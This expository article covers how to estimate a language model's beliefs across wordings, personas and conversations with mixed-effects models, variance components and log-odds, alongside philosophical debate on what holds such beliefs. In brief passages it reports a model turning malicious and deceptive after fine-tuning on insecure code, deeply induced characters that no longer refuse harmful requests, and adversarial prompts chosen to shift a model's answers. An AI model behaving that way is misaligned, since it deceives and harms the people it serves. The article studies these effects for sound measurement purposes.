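# Estimating a language model's beliefs across prompts and personas with mixed-effects and hierarchical models

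## Answers, prompts, personas and sources of variation

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that takes text as input and produces text in reply. Researchers question these models to learn what they treat as true or right, but their answers can vary. A model that rates a claim as probably true may rate it as doubtful when the researcher rephrases the question, assigns the model a persona (a character or role to adopt), or asks at the end of a long conversation. Everything in the input besides the question is called the context. A "belief" here means a degree of confidence in a claim, or a stance on a question, that a researcher attributes to a model from its answers, whether or not the model has a mind.

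Statisticians have long faced this kind of problem in data on pupils within schools or chicks within nests, where measurements vary for several reasons at once. They usually use a mixed-effects model, also called a hierarchical model, which is a regression that estimates an average and how much variation each source adds. Fitting one to a language model's answers gives an average belief and a measure of how much that belief varies between contexts. It is still unclear whether one number can describe what a language model believes or whether a distribution over contexts is needed.

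### How a language model produces an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given input, the program computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a simplified example in which four candidate tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 get probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the input, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

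A setting called temperature divides every score before the softmax step. In the same toy case, a temperature of 0.5 raises the top token's probability from 64% to 87%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 45%. Because tokens are drawn at random, a repeat (a fresh answer to identical input) can differ from the previous answer. The differences can grow when the system writes out its reasoning first, because an early random word becomes part of the input for everything after it.

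At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, but the answers can still differ between runs. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of adding can slightly change the total. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that in the fastest software this order depends on which other requests are being processed at the time. A difference in the last digit can then change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. A worse drawback for measuring belief is that the output is the same whether "yes" has a probability of 51% or 99%.

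### Ways of collecting an answer

The simplest way to ask a model whether a moderate rise in the minimum wage reduces teenage employment is to require a yes or no. Asking a hundred times gives a share of yeses, but that share is not a degree of belief. A forecaster who is 70% sure of rain and must say yes or no will sensibly say yes every time. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found something close to this in capable models, whose choices flip at a threshold of inferred belief, whereas the choices of weaker models follow belief only loosely. A hundred yeses from a capable model could therefore reflect a belief of 70% or 99%.

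Rating scales record the degree of agreement in more detail than forced choices do. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses both a forced choice between two opposed statements and a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. A rating of 70 might express complete confidence in a moderate position, so it is not the same as a probability of 70%.

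A researcher can also ask for the probability directly, which works with any model that returns text. Smolin and Wilder asked each language model 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: kidney-disease screening, a hidden-role game, and forecasts of social science experiments. The requested answers included a number between 0 and 1, a scale rating, probability ranges, yes/no decisions and bets. Stated probabilities were relatively good measures of the single underlying number that best accounted for all the answers, especially in the more capable models.

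In the remaining common format, instead of using a written answer, the researcher reads the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no" directly and rescales them to add up to one. A single query then gives the value that many repeats would only approximate. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) read the answers of 13 small open systems to personality questionnaires this way in *The Unsampled Truth*, but acknowledge that first-token probabilities can disagree with what a system writes when it answers freely. Commercial services often withhold these probabilities. In *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026) could neither read token probabilities nor set the temperature for GPT-5.5. The probability of a whole sentence can be high even for a false slogan, because, as *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) points out, it measures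 how likely the string of words is, whereas a direct question concerns whether the statement is true.

Different answer formats give different results. Kraisingkorn and colleagues asked language models to predict whether shoppers would take up offers, and measured how often each format gave a higher score to a shopper who did than to one who did not. Token probabilities read immediately did better than those read after a written rationale in 12 of 13 comparisons, by 1.5 to 14.5 percentage points. The gaps were largest for models with extra training for such tasks. For GPT-5.5, the comparison was between giving a number first and giving it after some prose, and the gap was only 1.4 points.

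In a starker case from *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 requests to Meta's Llama 3.3 to name one travel destination produced 2 different destinations, while a single request for a list with probabilities produced 35. The paper treats the single choices as the model's best guess and the list as its probabilities. That is a reasonable reading, but the list is also one random sample of text, so the request for it would need to be repeated too.

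It isn't settled which answer format is most accurate. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) collects earlier comparisons in which stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers each do best in at least one case. The format also affects the answer, so a study has to hold it constant or vary it deliberately.

### Why one answer cannot separate the causes

Suppose a researcher asks a language model to state a probability for the minimum-wage question, and the default assistant, the character the model shows when nobody assigns it another, answers 73%. (The numbers here and in the worked example below are invented.) Rewording the question as "Do higher minimum wages leave fewer teenagers in work?" changes the answer to 65%. The model answers 38% when given the persona of a union organiser, and 60% after reading a long essay on labour markets. Repeating the original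 input unchanged gives 77%.

Studies have observed all of these shifts. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes an experiment in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT systems had seemed to hold. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared survey answers from real people with answers from language models playing those people, and found that the persona descriptions explained substantially more of the variation in the models' answers than in the people's. Geng and colleagues found that models' stated beliefs shifted after debates, attempts at persuasion and ordinary reading.

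The 35-point gap between the default assistant and the union organiser may be due partly to the persona and partly to chance. If asked again, the same union organiser might answer 62%, which would shrink the gap to 11 points. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, make this point about prompt research in general. With one answer per prompt, a difference between prompts can't be distinguished from a difference between random draws, so they collected 100 responses from each of 12 language models to each of 10 prompts.

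Repeating the same prompt averages out only the chance variation in the answers. If the researcher always describes the union organiser in the same sentence, the effect of the persona can't be separated from the effect of that sentence. To address this, Schwager and colleagues crossed five personas with five versions each of the persona description, the instructions, the questionnaire item and the answer symbols, which makes 3,125 prompts per item.

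Even a large study can fail to separate two causes of variation. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), two language models rewrote complaints in the voices of different personas, and an automated system then decided on a remedy. About 39% of the variation within a complaint was specific to the combination of complaint, persona and rewriting model. Most of that is probably due to paraphrasing, but it could include persona effects that differ between the two rewriting models, and the design cannot separate the two. Several rewrites of the same complaint by the same model in the same voice would have helped.

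A system that declines to answer ten times out of ten has not shown a stable belief, so *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) records the spread across repeats in such cases as undefined, not as zero.

### Log-odds

Percentages are awkward to add and average because they cannot go below 0 or above 100. A persona that adds 20 points to a belief of 50% cannot add 20 points to a belief of 90%. Statisticians therefore usually convert a probability *p* to log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, so its log-odds are the logarithm of 4, or 1.39. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero. Log-odds of −1 convert back to odds of 0.37 to 1, which is a probability of 0.37/1.37, or 27%. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises 50% to 73% but 90% only to 96%, because the same shift in log-odds changes a probability by fewer percentage points when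 it is close to 0% or 100%.

The log-odds scale also suits the way language models compute probabilities. Under the softmax formula, at a temperature of 1, the log-odds between two tokens are the difference between their raw scores. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy case, the top two scores differ by 1.15, which gives odds of about 3.2 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the difference and raises the odds to about 10 to 1. Repeated sampling at a low temperature therefore makes a model look more decided than its probabilities at a temperature of 1 imply.

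### Fixed effects, random effects and partial pooling

Let three personas answer the minimum-wage question twice each, with the log-odds rounded to the nearest half.

| Persona | Stated probabilities | Log-odds | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union organiser | 38%, 62% | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Economist | 62%, 82% | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Shop owner | 82%, 92% | 1.5, 2.5 | 2.0 |

The overall average is 1.0, or 73%. If these three personas are the only ones of interest, perhaps because a company offers only these three, then their shifts from the average (−1, 0 and +1) are fixed effects. If they are three draws from a long list of possible personas, the shifts are random effects, and the main goal is to estimate how much such shifts vary across the list. Harrison, Donaldson and colleagues (2018), in *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology*, make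 the same distinction between three temperatures that an experimenter picks for a greenhouse and five animal populations that happen to be the ones measured. A mixed-effects model contains both kinds of effect. The default assistant would normally have a fixed effect, and a hundred sampled personas would have random effects. However, Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of Variance*, counted five definitions of "fixed" and "random" in use, not all of them compatible.

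A variance component is the part of the total variance that comes from one source. If three personas each answer twice, and each persona's two answers differ by 1, the variance between repeats is 0.5. If the persona averages are 0, 1 and 2, their variance is 1. This overstates how much the personas differ, because an average of two answers still varies by chance, with a variance of 0.5/2 = 0.25. Gelman gives the general rule that the variance among estimates equals, on average, the true variance plus the variance due to estimation. Subtracting 0.25 from 1 gives an estimated variance of 0.75 for personas.

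The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variance that lies between groups, here 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6. It is also the expected correlation between two answers from the same persona. An ICC of zero would mean that knowing the persona doesn't help predict the answer, and an ICC of one would mean that repeated answers from the same persona always agree.

Partial pooling uses these components to improve the estimate for each persona. The shop owner's average of 2.0 is based on only two answers and is probably partly due to chance, so the statistical model moves it towards the overall average. The weight on the persona's own data is 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25) = 0.75, which gives an estimate of 1.75, or 85% compared with 88% for the raw average. If the shop owner had answered only once, with log-odds of 2.0, the weight would fall to 0.6 and the estimate to 1.6. With twenty answers, the estimate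 would stay close to the raw average. Three personas are enough to show the arithmetic but too few for a study, because Harrison and colleagues recommend at least five groups for estimating the variance between them.

### The uncertainty of an average and the spread behind it

The average of these six answers is 1.0, and its standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average, is 0.58. This is the square root of 1/3, because there are three persona averages with a variance of 1. Treating the six answers as independent would give 0.43, which is too small because two answers from the same persona partly repeat each other.

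With 300 personas and the same variances, the standard error drops to 0.06, and one standard error either side of the average runs from 72% to 74%. The extra personas don't reduce the spread between personas. Its standard deviation is still the square root of 0.75, or 0.87, so if the shifts follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of personas lie between 53% and 87%. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, draws this distinction for medical papers, where the standard deviation describes how dispersed the data are and the standard error describes how precise the mean is. A reader who sees "73%, give or take 1" could easily and wrongly conclude that the language model will answer about 73% whatever its persona.

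This lets data answer the opening question. One number is enough to describe the belief if the variance components for wording, persona and earlier conversation are all close to zero. If they are large, the average may be a value that few contexts produce. Smolin and Wilder found that a single number per case predicts a capable system's answers to many differently framed requests. This is good evidence for coherence, but those requests did not assign different personas. They also found that beliefs change as a system reasons, and they leave open whether a belief belongs to the underlying language model, to one conversation or to a persona. A language model's beliefs could be coherent within each context but differ between contexts.

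## Deciding whose belief to estimate, and over which prompts and personas

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns input into output. A company can run the same weights in thousands of conversations at once, some with the default assistant and some with other personas. If the default assistant rates the minimum-wage claim at 73% and the union organiser rates it at 38%, a researcher could report either figure, or an average of many such figures. Software can calculate any of these, so the researcher has to decide beforehand what holds the belief and which contexts count. Those two decisions define the estimand, the exact quantity the study aims to estimate.

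### What could hold a belief

People who say that "Claude thinks" something usually attribute the belief to the language model as a whole. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users instead talk to something tied to the memory of one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list his reasons for rejecting the model as the thing users talk to. The model is an abstract function that exists whether or not any computer runs it, and it doesn't change during a conversation, although the thing the user talks to does. The same weights also behave so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs fits them. This last reason is partly an empirical claim, which variance estimates can help test.

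Hardware is a poor candidate because a company may process successive steps of one conversation in different cities, and each machine handles many conversations at once. A better candidate is the virtual instance, meaning the language model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of which machines it runs on. But some services switch language models partway through a conversation, for instance from a fast one to one that reasons at length. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a chain of instances in which each takes over the conversation history from the one before.

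Beckmann and Butlin think a switch of language model breaks the chain. A language model stores intermediate results for every token it reads or writes, and uses them to process later tokens. They cite an experiment in which Claude had to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A representation of the word "rabbit" became active before Claude began the next line and steered the line towards that ending. If a different language model took over mid-line, it would receive the words but not the stored plan, and might end the line with "habit". Whoever is right, a study should record which language model produced each answer, because a service that switches models without notice adds a source of variation.

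Jonathan Birch denies that anything persists through a conversation. *What's it like to be a chat?* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes his analogy of a patient who sees a new doctor at every visit. Each doctor passes a full transcript to the next, but nobody would say that the patient has had the same doctor throughout. Birch thinks that a transcript likewise cannot turn the steps of a chatbot conversation into one continuing mind. Keeling and Street reply that two running copies of a language model, unlike two doctors, are exact functional duplicates. If the second doctor had all the first one's memories and dispositions, the patient might well accept that there was continuity between them. Beckmann and Butlin add that the stored results carry far more information than the transcript. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate channels of stored results.

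Keeling and Street acknowledge that the appeal to duplicates doesn't cover services that send messages to different language models. For those services, they argue that the user and the language model produce the character jointly, each by modelling the other, so the character was never inside one network. If the user helps to produce the character, a script that sends 10,000 questions may not measure the same thing that a person meets in conversation.

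In *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025), as Beckmann and Butlin summarise it, Goldstein and Lederman start from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. The believer is then the entity whose behaviour can be predicted well from a fairly simple, coherent set of beliefs, without dividing the system too finely. They conclude that instances meet this standard but whole language models do not. Their argument is the easiest of these to connect with a mixed-effects model, because a statistician reasons in much the same way when deciding how to group data.

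Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's definition of a "quasi-belief", which a system has if an observer can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief. Chalmers does not claim that predictive success is enough for real belief, and he admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them too. This low bar helps with measurement, because a researcher can estimate a quasi-belief without a theory of mind. Congdon objects that a single prompt can turn the assistant into a villain and invert its quasi-beliefs, which then look more like predictions about the current text than like a psychological state. The objection is strong against attributing beliefs to the language model as a whole but weaker against attributing them to characters, because a character that reliably answers as a villain is still predictable.

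### Simulated characters and stable personas

Other writers doubt that a language model is a single believer. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Janus described a language model as an engine that can produce any number of characters to suit the text so far. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, recommend describing chatbots in terms of role play, which lets people use everyday words such as "believes" without ascribing human characteristics that the systems lack. On this view, averaging over all personas gives a result that is nobody's belief, a bit like the average opinion of all the characters in a novelist's books.

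Beckmann and Butlin think that this picture gives too little weight to a few recurring characters. Developers train language models heavily towards one of them, the helpful assistant. A malicious character also seems to have a stable basis inside the network. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, the model gave malicious or deceptive answers to half of a set of questions unrelated to code.

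In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the open model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into presenting itself as conscious. Without changing the text, they edited the stored results from the model's earlier turns by about 15% along one direction. When they asked it ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. They describe the result as preliminary, but it suggests that the character has a physical trace that carries over from one turn to the next.

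Beckmann and Butlin draw two further candidates from this evidence. One is a persona within a single conversation, so a conversation that drifts from the assistant to the "conscious" character would contain two minds in succession. The other is a persona across all the conversations in which the same language model adopts it. The difficulty with the second candidate is that its parts share no memories, so one mind could believe incompatible things that two users told it in separate conversations. Beckmann and Butlin do not choose among these two candidates and the virtual instance.

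### Four estimands

These views correspond to different quantities in a statistical model. In a simple version, the log-odds of one answer are

log-odds = μ + persona shift + conversation shift + wording shift + chance variation between repeats,

where μ is the average over all the contexts in the target population. Suppose that μ is 0.4, that the union organiser's shift is −0.9, and that one conversation in which the organiser has read a long essay adds 0.6. (These numbers are invented too.) The average over contexts is then 60%, the organiser's own average is 38%, and the value for that conversation is 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.1, or 52%. The default assistant, with a fixed effect of its own, might stand at 1.0, or 73%.

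| Estimand | What stays constant | What varies | Holder it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over contexts | The question | Persona, conversation, wording, repeat | The language model as a whole |
| A persona's own average | Question and persona | Conversation, wording, repeat | A persona across conversations |
| A conversation's own value | Question, persona and earlier text | Wording, repeat | A virtual instance, a thread, or a persona within one conversation |
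| The default assistant's value | Question, with no assigned persona | Conversation, wording, repeat | The assistant as a persona |

A researcher can estimate a conversation's own value for a language model by copying the conversation and ending each copy with a different wording of the question, so that the model answers each wording without having seen the others. This would be hard to do with a person, who remembers the previous question. The same branching can test whether one belief lies behind several answers.

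For many practical purposes, the default assistant's belief is the natural one to estimate, since users who assign no persona talk to the default assistant. Estimating it also requires the weakest assumptions, because researchers don't have to define a typical persona. They still have to choose a population of wordings and earlier conversations, and the estimate doesn't describe the language model under any other persona.

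### What patterns of variance can show

Beckmann and Butlin's candidates can be translated fairly directly into variance components, though they do not do this themselves. If no source adds much variance, it is reasonable to attribute the belief to the language model as a whole. If personas differ a lot but each gives much the same answer in every conversation, the persona is the level at which a belief predicts behaviour. If two conversations with the same persona differ as much as two with different personas, the persona label predicts little, and the conversation is the better unit as long as rewordings within it agree. If rewordings within a conversation disagree as much as different conversations and personas do, none of the candidates has a stable belief on that question.

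Keeling and Street describe a version of the simulator view, due to Shanahan and colleagues, in which a language model keeps many possible characters open at the start and narrows them down as the conversation adds constraints. If so, repeats after a one-line prompt should vary more than repeats after a long conversation, because each run may settle on a different character. A researcher who collects repeats only from short prompts would attribute this extra variation to chance.

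The shape of the spread across personas matters as well as its size. A persona can recur across conversations only if it has fairly sharp boundaries, so the averages of many recurring personas should fall into clumps, whereas they should spread smoothly if personas blend into one another. A mixed-effects model that assumes a bell curve for personas can give the same variance in both cases, so the researcher has to plot the persona averages to tell them apart.

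Statistics cannot settle parts of the dispute. Beckmann and Butlin imagine a user whose account disappears and who then coaxes the same character out of the same language model in a new conversation. Someone who identifies minds with personas across conversations will say that the old character is back, while someone who identifies them with personas in single conversations will say that a new one has appeared with the same traits. Both expect the model to give the same answers to every question. Similarly, when a character changes in mid-conversation, we cannot tell from the data whether one mind has changed or another has replaced it. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his skull. Most people still regard him as one man.

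Variance can't separate beliefs from quasi-beliefs either, because Chalmers defines quasi-beliefs by behaviour alone. Low variance also doesn't show that a language model is sincere, since a developer could train it to give the same stock reply in every context.

### Clark's fallacy and the choice between fixed and random

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, the error of treating a sample of words as if it were all the words. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell his example, which originated with Coleman in 1964. Suppose people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. One experimenter picks a few nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them, and finds a significant advantage for nouns. A second experimenter picks other words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Each result may be sound for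 the words tested, because some words are easier than others, and testing more people will only make it more significant. But neither experimenter has learned anything about nouns and verbs in general, because each analysis ignores the variation between words.

Ball and colleagues showed that the same error is easy to make when testing language models. They gave GPT-4 random lists of the words "mango" and "peach" and asked how many times "mango" appeared. For lists of 20 words, GPT-4 was right in 48.2% of 500 trials when the question came before the list, and in 76.2% when the list came first. Replacing the fruits with "airedale" and "aspidistra" in the question-first version lowered the score to 29.6%. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 4.4 points either side of 48.2%, but that margin accounts only for the random choice of lists. GPT-4 is an old system now, but the statistical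 mistake would be the same with any other.

A study that asks the minimum-wage question 10,000 times in one wording would be wrong to report a tight interval for the model's belief across wordings. Suppose the variance in log-odds is 0.25 between wordings and 0.5 between repeats of the same wording. With one wording and 10,000 repeats, the standard error for the average over wordings is the square root of 0.25/1 + 0.5/10,000, or 0.50. With 25 wordings and one answer to each, it is the square root of 0.25/25 + 0.5/25, or 0.17, even though the study collects far fewer answers.

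The choice between fixed and random effects therefore depends on how widely the claim is meant to apply, and one study may need random effects for several kinds of item. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short emotional texts before moral dilemmas and fitted mixed-effects models with a random effect for each dilemma, to account for some dilemmas being easier than others. But the ten unpleasant texts are also a sample, drawn from a database of short narratives, so a conclusion about unpleasant texts in general requires a random effect for each text too.

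However, calling an effect random does not make the items a random sample. A researcher can apply the formula to any 25 wordings, but if they wrote all 25 quickly and in much the same style, the interval applies only to wordings like those.

### An early average over question forms

Averaging a language model's belief over wordings goes back at least to Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They gave 28 models 687 moral scenarios with an obvious right choice and 680 without one. Each scenario had two possible actions, and they asked about it in six forms, using three templates and both orders of the actions. They sampled several answers to each form at a temperature of 1.

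Their main estimand is the marginal action likelihood, the probability that the language model chooses an action when the question form is itself random:

P(action) = the sum over question forms of P(action given that form) × P(form).

Suppose a language model chooses to tell a white lie 90% of the time under three of the forms and 30% of the time under the other three. With equal weights, as in the study, the marginal likelihood is 60%. If real users phrased four-fifths of their questions in the first three ways, weights that matched their usage would give 78%. Scherrer and colleagues say the analyst has to choose the weights, because a natural distribution would require a model of how a typical user asks.

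They also separated two ways a language model can be undecided. It might choose each action half the time under every form, or always choose one action under three forms and the other under the remaining three. Each action's marginal likelihood is 50% in both cases. The study distinguishes them using entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is one bit for an even choice between two options and zero for a certain one. The average entropy within forms is one bit in the first case and zero in the second. A separate consistency score, which measures how similar the answers are across forms, is also one in the first case and zero in the second. For probabilities, these measures play roughly the same role as within-group and between-group variances in a mixed-effects model. Scherrer and colleagues found the second case hard to interpret because the language model seems to hold definite beliefs that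 depend on how someone asks.

Unlike the estimand in a typical mixed-effects analysis, this one covers only the six forms, so the result doesn't generalize to a seventh. It is also an average of probabilities, whereas μ is an average of log-odds. If two wordings produce 50% and 90%, the average probability is 70%, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 75%. A report therefore needs to state the scale when it defines the estimand.

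### When a paraphrase asks the same question

Treating wordings as random draws assumes that they are exchangeable: before seeing the answers, the researcher has no reason to expect a higher answer from one wording than another, and could shuffle their labels without losing information. Wordings often aren't exchangeable. For example, anyone who has seen a language model favour the first option on a list will expect the order of options to matter. Known features like option order should have fixed effects, so that the random effect describes only the differences nobody predicted.

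The assumption also requires that the wordings mean the same thing. In the invented minimum-wage example, the rewording left out "moderate". An economist could reasonably answer the two versions differently, so the gap between 73% and 65% may partly be a sensible response to the change in meaning. A fair test is whether someone who fully understood both wordings could answer them differently without contradicting themselves.

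Researchers should apply that test before they see any answers. If they discard wordings that produce unusual results, assuming that these must have meant something else, the wording variance will shrink towards zero however the language model behaves. Intuition about which changes are harmless can't replace the test, because it comes from experience with people. Ball and colleagues knew that their two counting questions were equivalent because both had the same correct answer, yet GPT-4's accuracy differed by 28 points between them. Questions of belief usually have no answer key, so researchers must rely on judgements about meaning, preferably from people who don't know the results.

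Earlier conversation raises a similar problem. A language model that changes its estimate after reading a careful essay on labour markets might be reasoning well, because the essay contains evidence. But a description of a foul smell has no bearing on whether to help an injured stranger. Shaw and colleagues nevertheless found that unpleasant texts of this sort lowered the probability of the moral choice in Llama 3.2 3B by more than 30 percentage points on average, even in unambiguous cases. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4.1 and often not statistically significant. A single variance component for "conversation" would mix these irrelevant shifts with responses to evidence, so it is better to estimate separate components for relevant and irrelevant contexts.

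### Personas without a population

Survey researchers start from a sampling frame, a list such as an electoral register from which they can draw members of the population with known probabilities. No such list exists for personas. A persona can be any description that someone might type, and nobody has said how often a retired beekeeper, for example, should appear relative to a fictional character.

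Using a very large persona library does not solve this. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) used 200,000 descriptions from PersonaHub, a collection of synthetic personas. Because PersonaHub matches neither a real population nor the actual users of language models, they rightly treat it as a "stress-test corpus" for finding how far answers can move, not as a sampling frame for estimating how common each political position is. An average over 200,000 personas would have a tiny standard error, but it would describe PersonaHub, and a library with more farmers or more activists could produce a different average. Bernardelle and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a second library, a sensible way to check whether a finding depends on the source.

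It might be possible to cover the range of personas systematically without knowing how common they are. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Lu and colleagues (2026), who had three open models play 275 roles, from "analyst" to "ghost", and recorded the models' internal activity in each role. Four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, compared with 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The main dimension ran from roles similar to the default assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as demon and nomad. A researcher could choose personas at regular intervals along such a dimension. This would give good coverage, but the dimensions depend on which 275 roles were used, so the method still wouldn't supply the weights for an average.

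### Role-play and sincere answers

When a language model playing a union organiser gives a probability of 38%, it may be stating what the organiser persona believes, or what it predicts a typical organiser would say. If it is predicting, a large variance between personas reflects what the model has learned about how people differ, and its own belief may still be stable.

Evidence from language models' internal representations suggests that whose belief to estimate depends on how deeply the model has adopted a character. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a study by Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), which found that models could play historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of true and false stayed largely intact. Training that made a model broadly malicious changed those representations more. Lampinen and colleagues (2026), however, found that an internal direction marking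 claims as true or false can change with the character. Beckmann and Butlin therefore distinguish shallow roles from deeper personas. For instance, an assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model in which researchers have induced the character more deeply does not.

Most personas in belief studies come from a sentence or two of instructions, so on this evidence their answers are more likely to be portrayals than changes of belief. Telling the language model to drop the role and asking again is an ambiguous check. If the answer returns to 73%, the organiser's 38% may have been an act, or a different persona may now be answering. A better check is whether the answer affects behaviour that the role doesn't dictate, such as a later calculation that depends on the claim. Long conversations make portrayals and changes of belief even harder to tell apart, because the language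 model keeps "refining the role it is playing", as *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) puts it, and an assigned persona may not be the same character after fifty turns as it was after one.

The default assistant is also a character that developers have trained the language model to play, so its answers may also be performances. There is more reason to treat them as sincere than those of an assigned persona, mainly because the training goes deeper and the character is more stable. A study can avoid overclaiming by describing a result as, for example, "the probability the language model gives as a union organiser" and by leaving assigned personas out of any average it calls the language model's belief, unless it has evidence that they are more than performances.

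### Three target populations

The average and the variance both depend on which contexts the researcher includes. Suppose that ordinary personas give log-odds of 1.0 and villains give −2.0. If 1% of personas are villains, the average is 0.97 (a probability of 73%) and the standard deviation between personas is 0.30. If 10% are villains, the average falls to 0.7 (67%) and the standard deviation rises to 0.90. If half are villains, the average is −0.5 (38%) and the standard deviation is 1.5. The language model is the same in all three cases, so a result such as "persona explains 60% of the variance" depends on the list of personas as well as on the model.

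One possible target is deployment traffic, the mix of contexts in which people actually use the system. An average over traffic has a clear meaning because it is the answer a randomly chosen user would get on average, and actual use determines the weights, not the researcher. The data are hard to get because companies hold most of the records, and the mix changes as products and habits change. A question may also tend to come up in unusual contexts. For example, someone who asks about the minimum wage may already have spent ten messages complaining about an employer. The contexts for each question should therefore come from conversations in which it arises.

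A designed grid crosses chosen wordings, personas and conversations, usually in equal numbers, like the 3,125 prompts per item that Schwager and colleagues used. This is the best design for separating causes, because each persona is paired with each wording equally often. However, the equal weights are chosen for convenience, and the grid's overall average doesn't reflect any user's experience. A researcher who knows roughly how people use the model can use survey methods to reweight the grid towards real use. Otherwise, the effects of particular wordings and personas are more useful to report than the overall average.

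Adversarial cases are contexts that someone has searched for because they change the answer. Random effects suit them badly because a person who tries 500 prompts and keeps the one that moves the belief furthest has not drawn at random from a normal distribution. The appropriate estimand is an extreme, such as the largest shift a tester can produce within a fixed number of attempts. It measures how far a determined user can push the system, which is a security question, and should be reported separately. Even a few adversarial prompts, averaged in with ordinary contexts, can change the estimated belief, as the villains do in the example above. The size of the change depends mainly on how many the tester chose to include.

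## Building and fitting the statistical model

Suppose a researcher wants the average log-odds that a language model gives the minimum-wage claim, taken over a population of wordings and personas. The researcher writes 20 wordings with the same meaning, draws 30 personas from a library, and asks for a stated probability five times under every combination of the two. Each request starts a fresh conversation, so earlier conversation plays no part. This produces 20 × 30 × 5 = 3,000 answers. (The study and all its numbers are invented.)

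The answers go into a table with one row for each.

| Wording | Persona | Repeat | Stated probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12 | 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 7 | 12 | 2 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 7 | 13 | 1 | 85% | 1.73 |
| 8 | 12 | 1 | 55% | 0.20 |

A stated probability of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so the researcher has to choose a substitute before seeing the data. Replacing 100% with 99.5% gives log-odds of 5.3, while 99.9% gives 6.9. If many answers are at the ends of the scale, this choice can noticeably change the estimated variances, so treating the answers as ordered categories is safer.

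### The crossed model

The statistical model treats each log-odds value *y* as a sum:

y = μ + wording + persona + wording × persona + repeat noise

As before, μ is the average over the target population. All answers to the same wording share a wording shift, and all answers from the same persona share a persona shift. The wording × persona term, called an interaction, is the extra shift for a particular pairing. For example, a wording that mentions employers' costs might move the union organiser's answer but not the economist's. Repeat noise is whatever differs between the five answers to identical input. For the first row of the table, the sum might be 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.9 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.4.

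The researcher can't observe these shifts directly. The statistical model assumes that each kind of shift comes from its own normal distribution with mean zero, independently of the others, and the researcher estimates each distribution's variance. In the invented study, μ is 0.8 and the variances are as follows.

| Source | Variance | Share of total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.10 | 7% | 0.32 |
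| Persona | 0.90 | 60% | 0.95 |
| Wording × persona | 0.20 | 13% | 0.45 |
| Repeats | 0.30 | 20% | 0.55 |
| Total | 1.50 | 100% | 1.22 |

The standard deviations matter as much as the shares of variance, because squaring makes small differences look smaller. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether language models encourage one-sided emotional attachment, attributes only 3.1% of the random-effect variance in its overall score to differences between characters. But the standard deviation between characters was 0.198 times the residual standard deviation, above the 0.15 limit the researchers had set in advance for calling it negligible. They therefore described the characters as a minor source of variation and did not claim that the choice of character made no difference.

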